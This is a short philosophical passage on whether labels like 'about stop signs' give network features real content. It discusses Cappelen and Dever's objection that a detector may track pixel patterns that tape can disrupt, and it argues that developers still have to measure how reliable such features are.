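Labels would still be useful for predicting what a network will do with new inputs. If a feature that makes a truck brake is about people, we expect the truck to brake for a person in an unfamiliar uniform. Cappelen and Dever consider treating a detector's output simply as evidence, without assigning it content. They object that a network trained to detect stop signs may really respond to some complicated pattern of pixels that coincided with stop signs in training. A few pieces of tape can remove that pattern from a stop sign, so we need a reason to expect the pattern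 and the signs to keep coinciding. They suspect that a full theory of when such evidence is reliable would be close to a theory of content.

That may be so, but calling the feature "about stop signs" does not make it respond to a sign with tape on it. With or without the label, the developer has to find out how often the feature stays inactive when there is a stop sign ahead.
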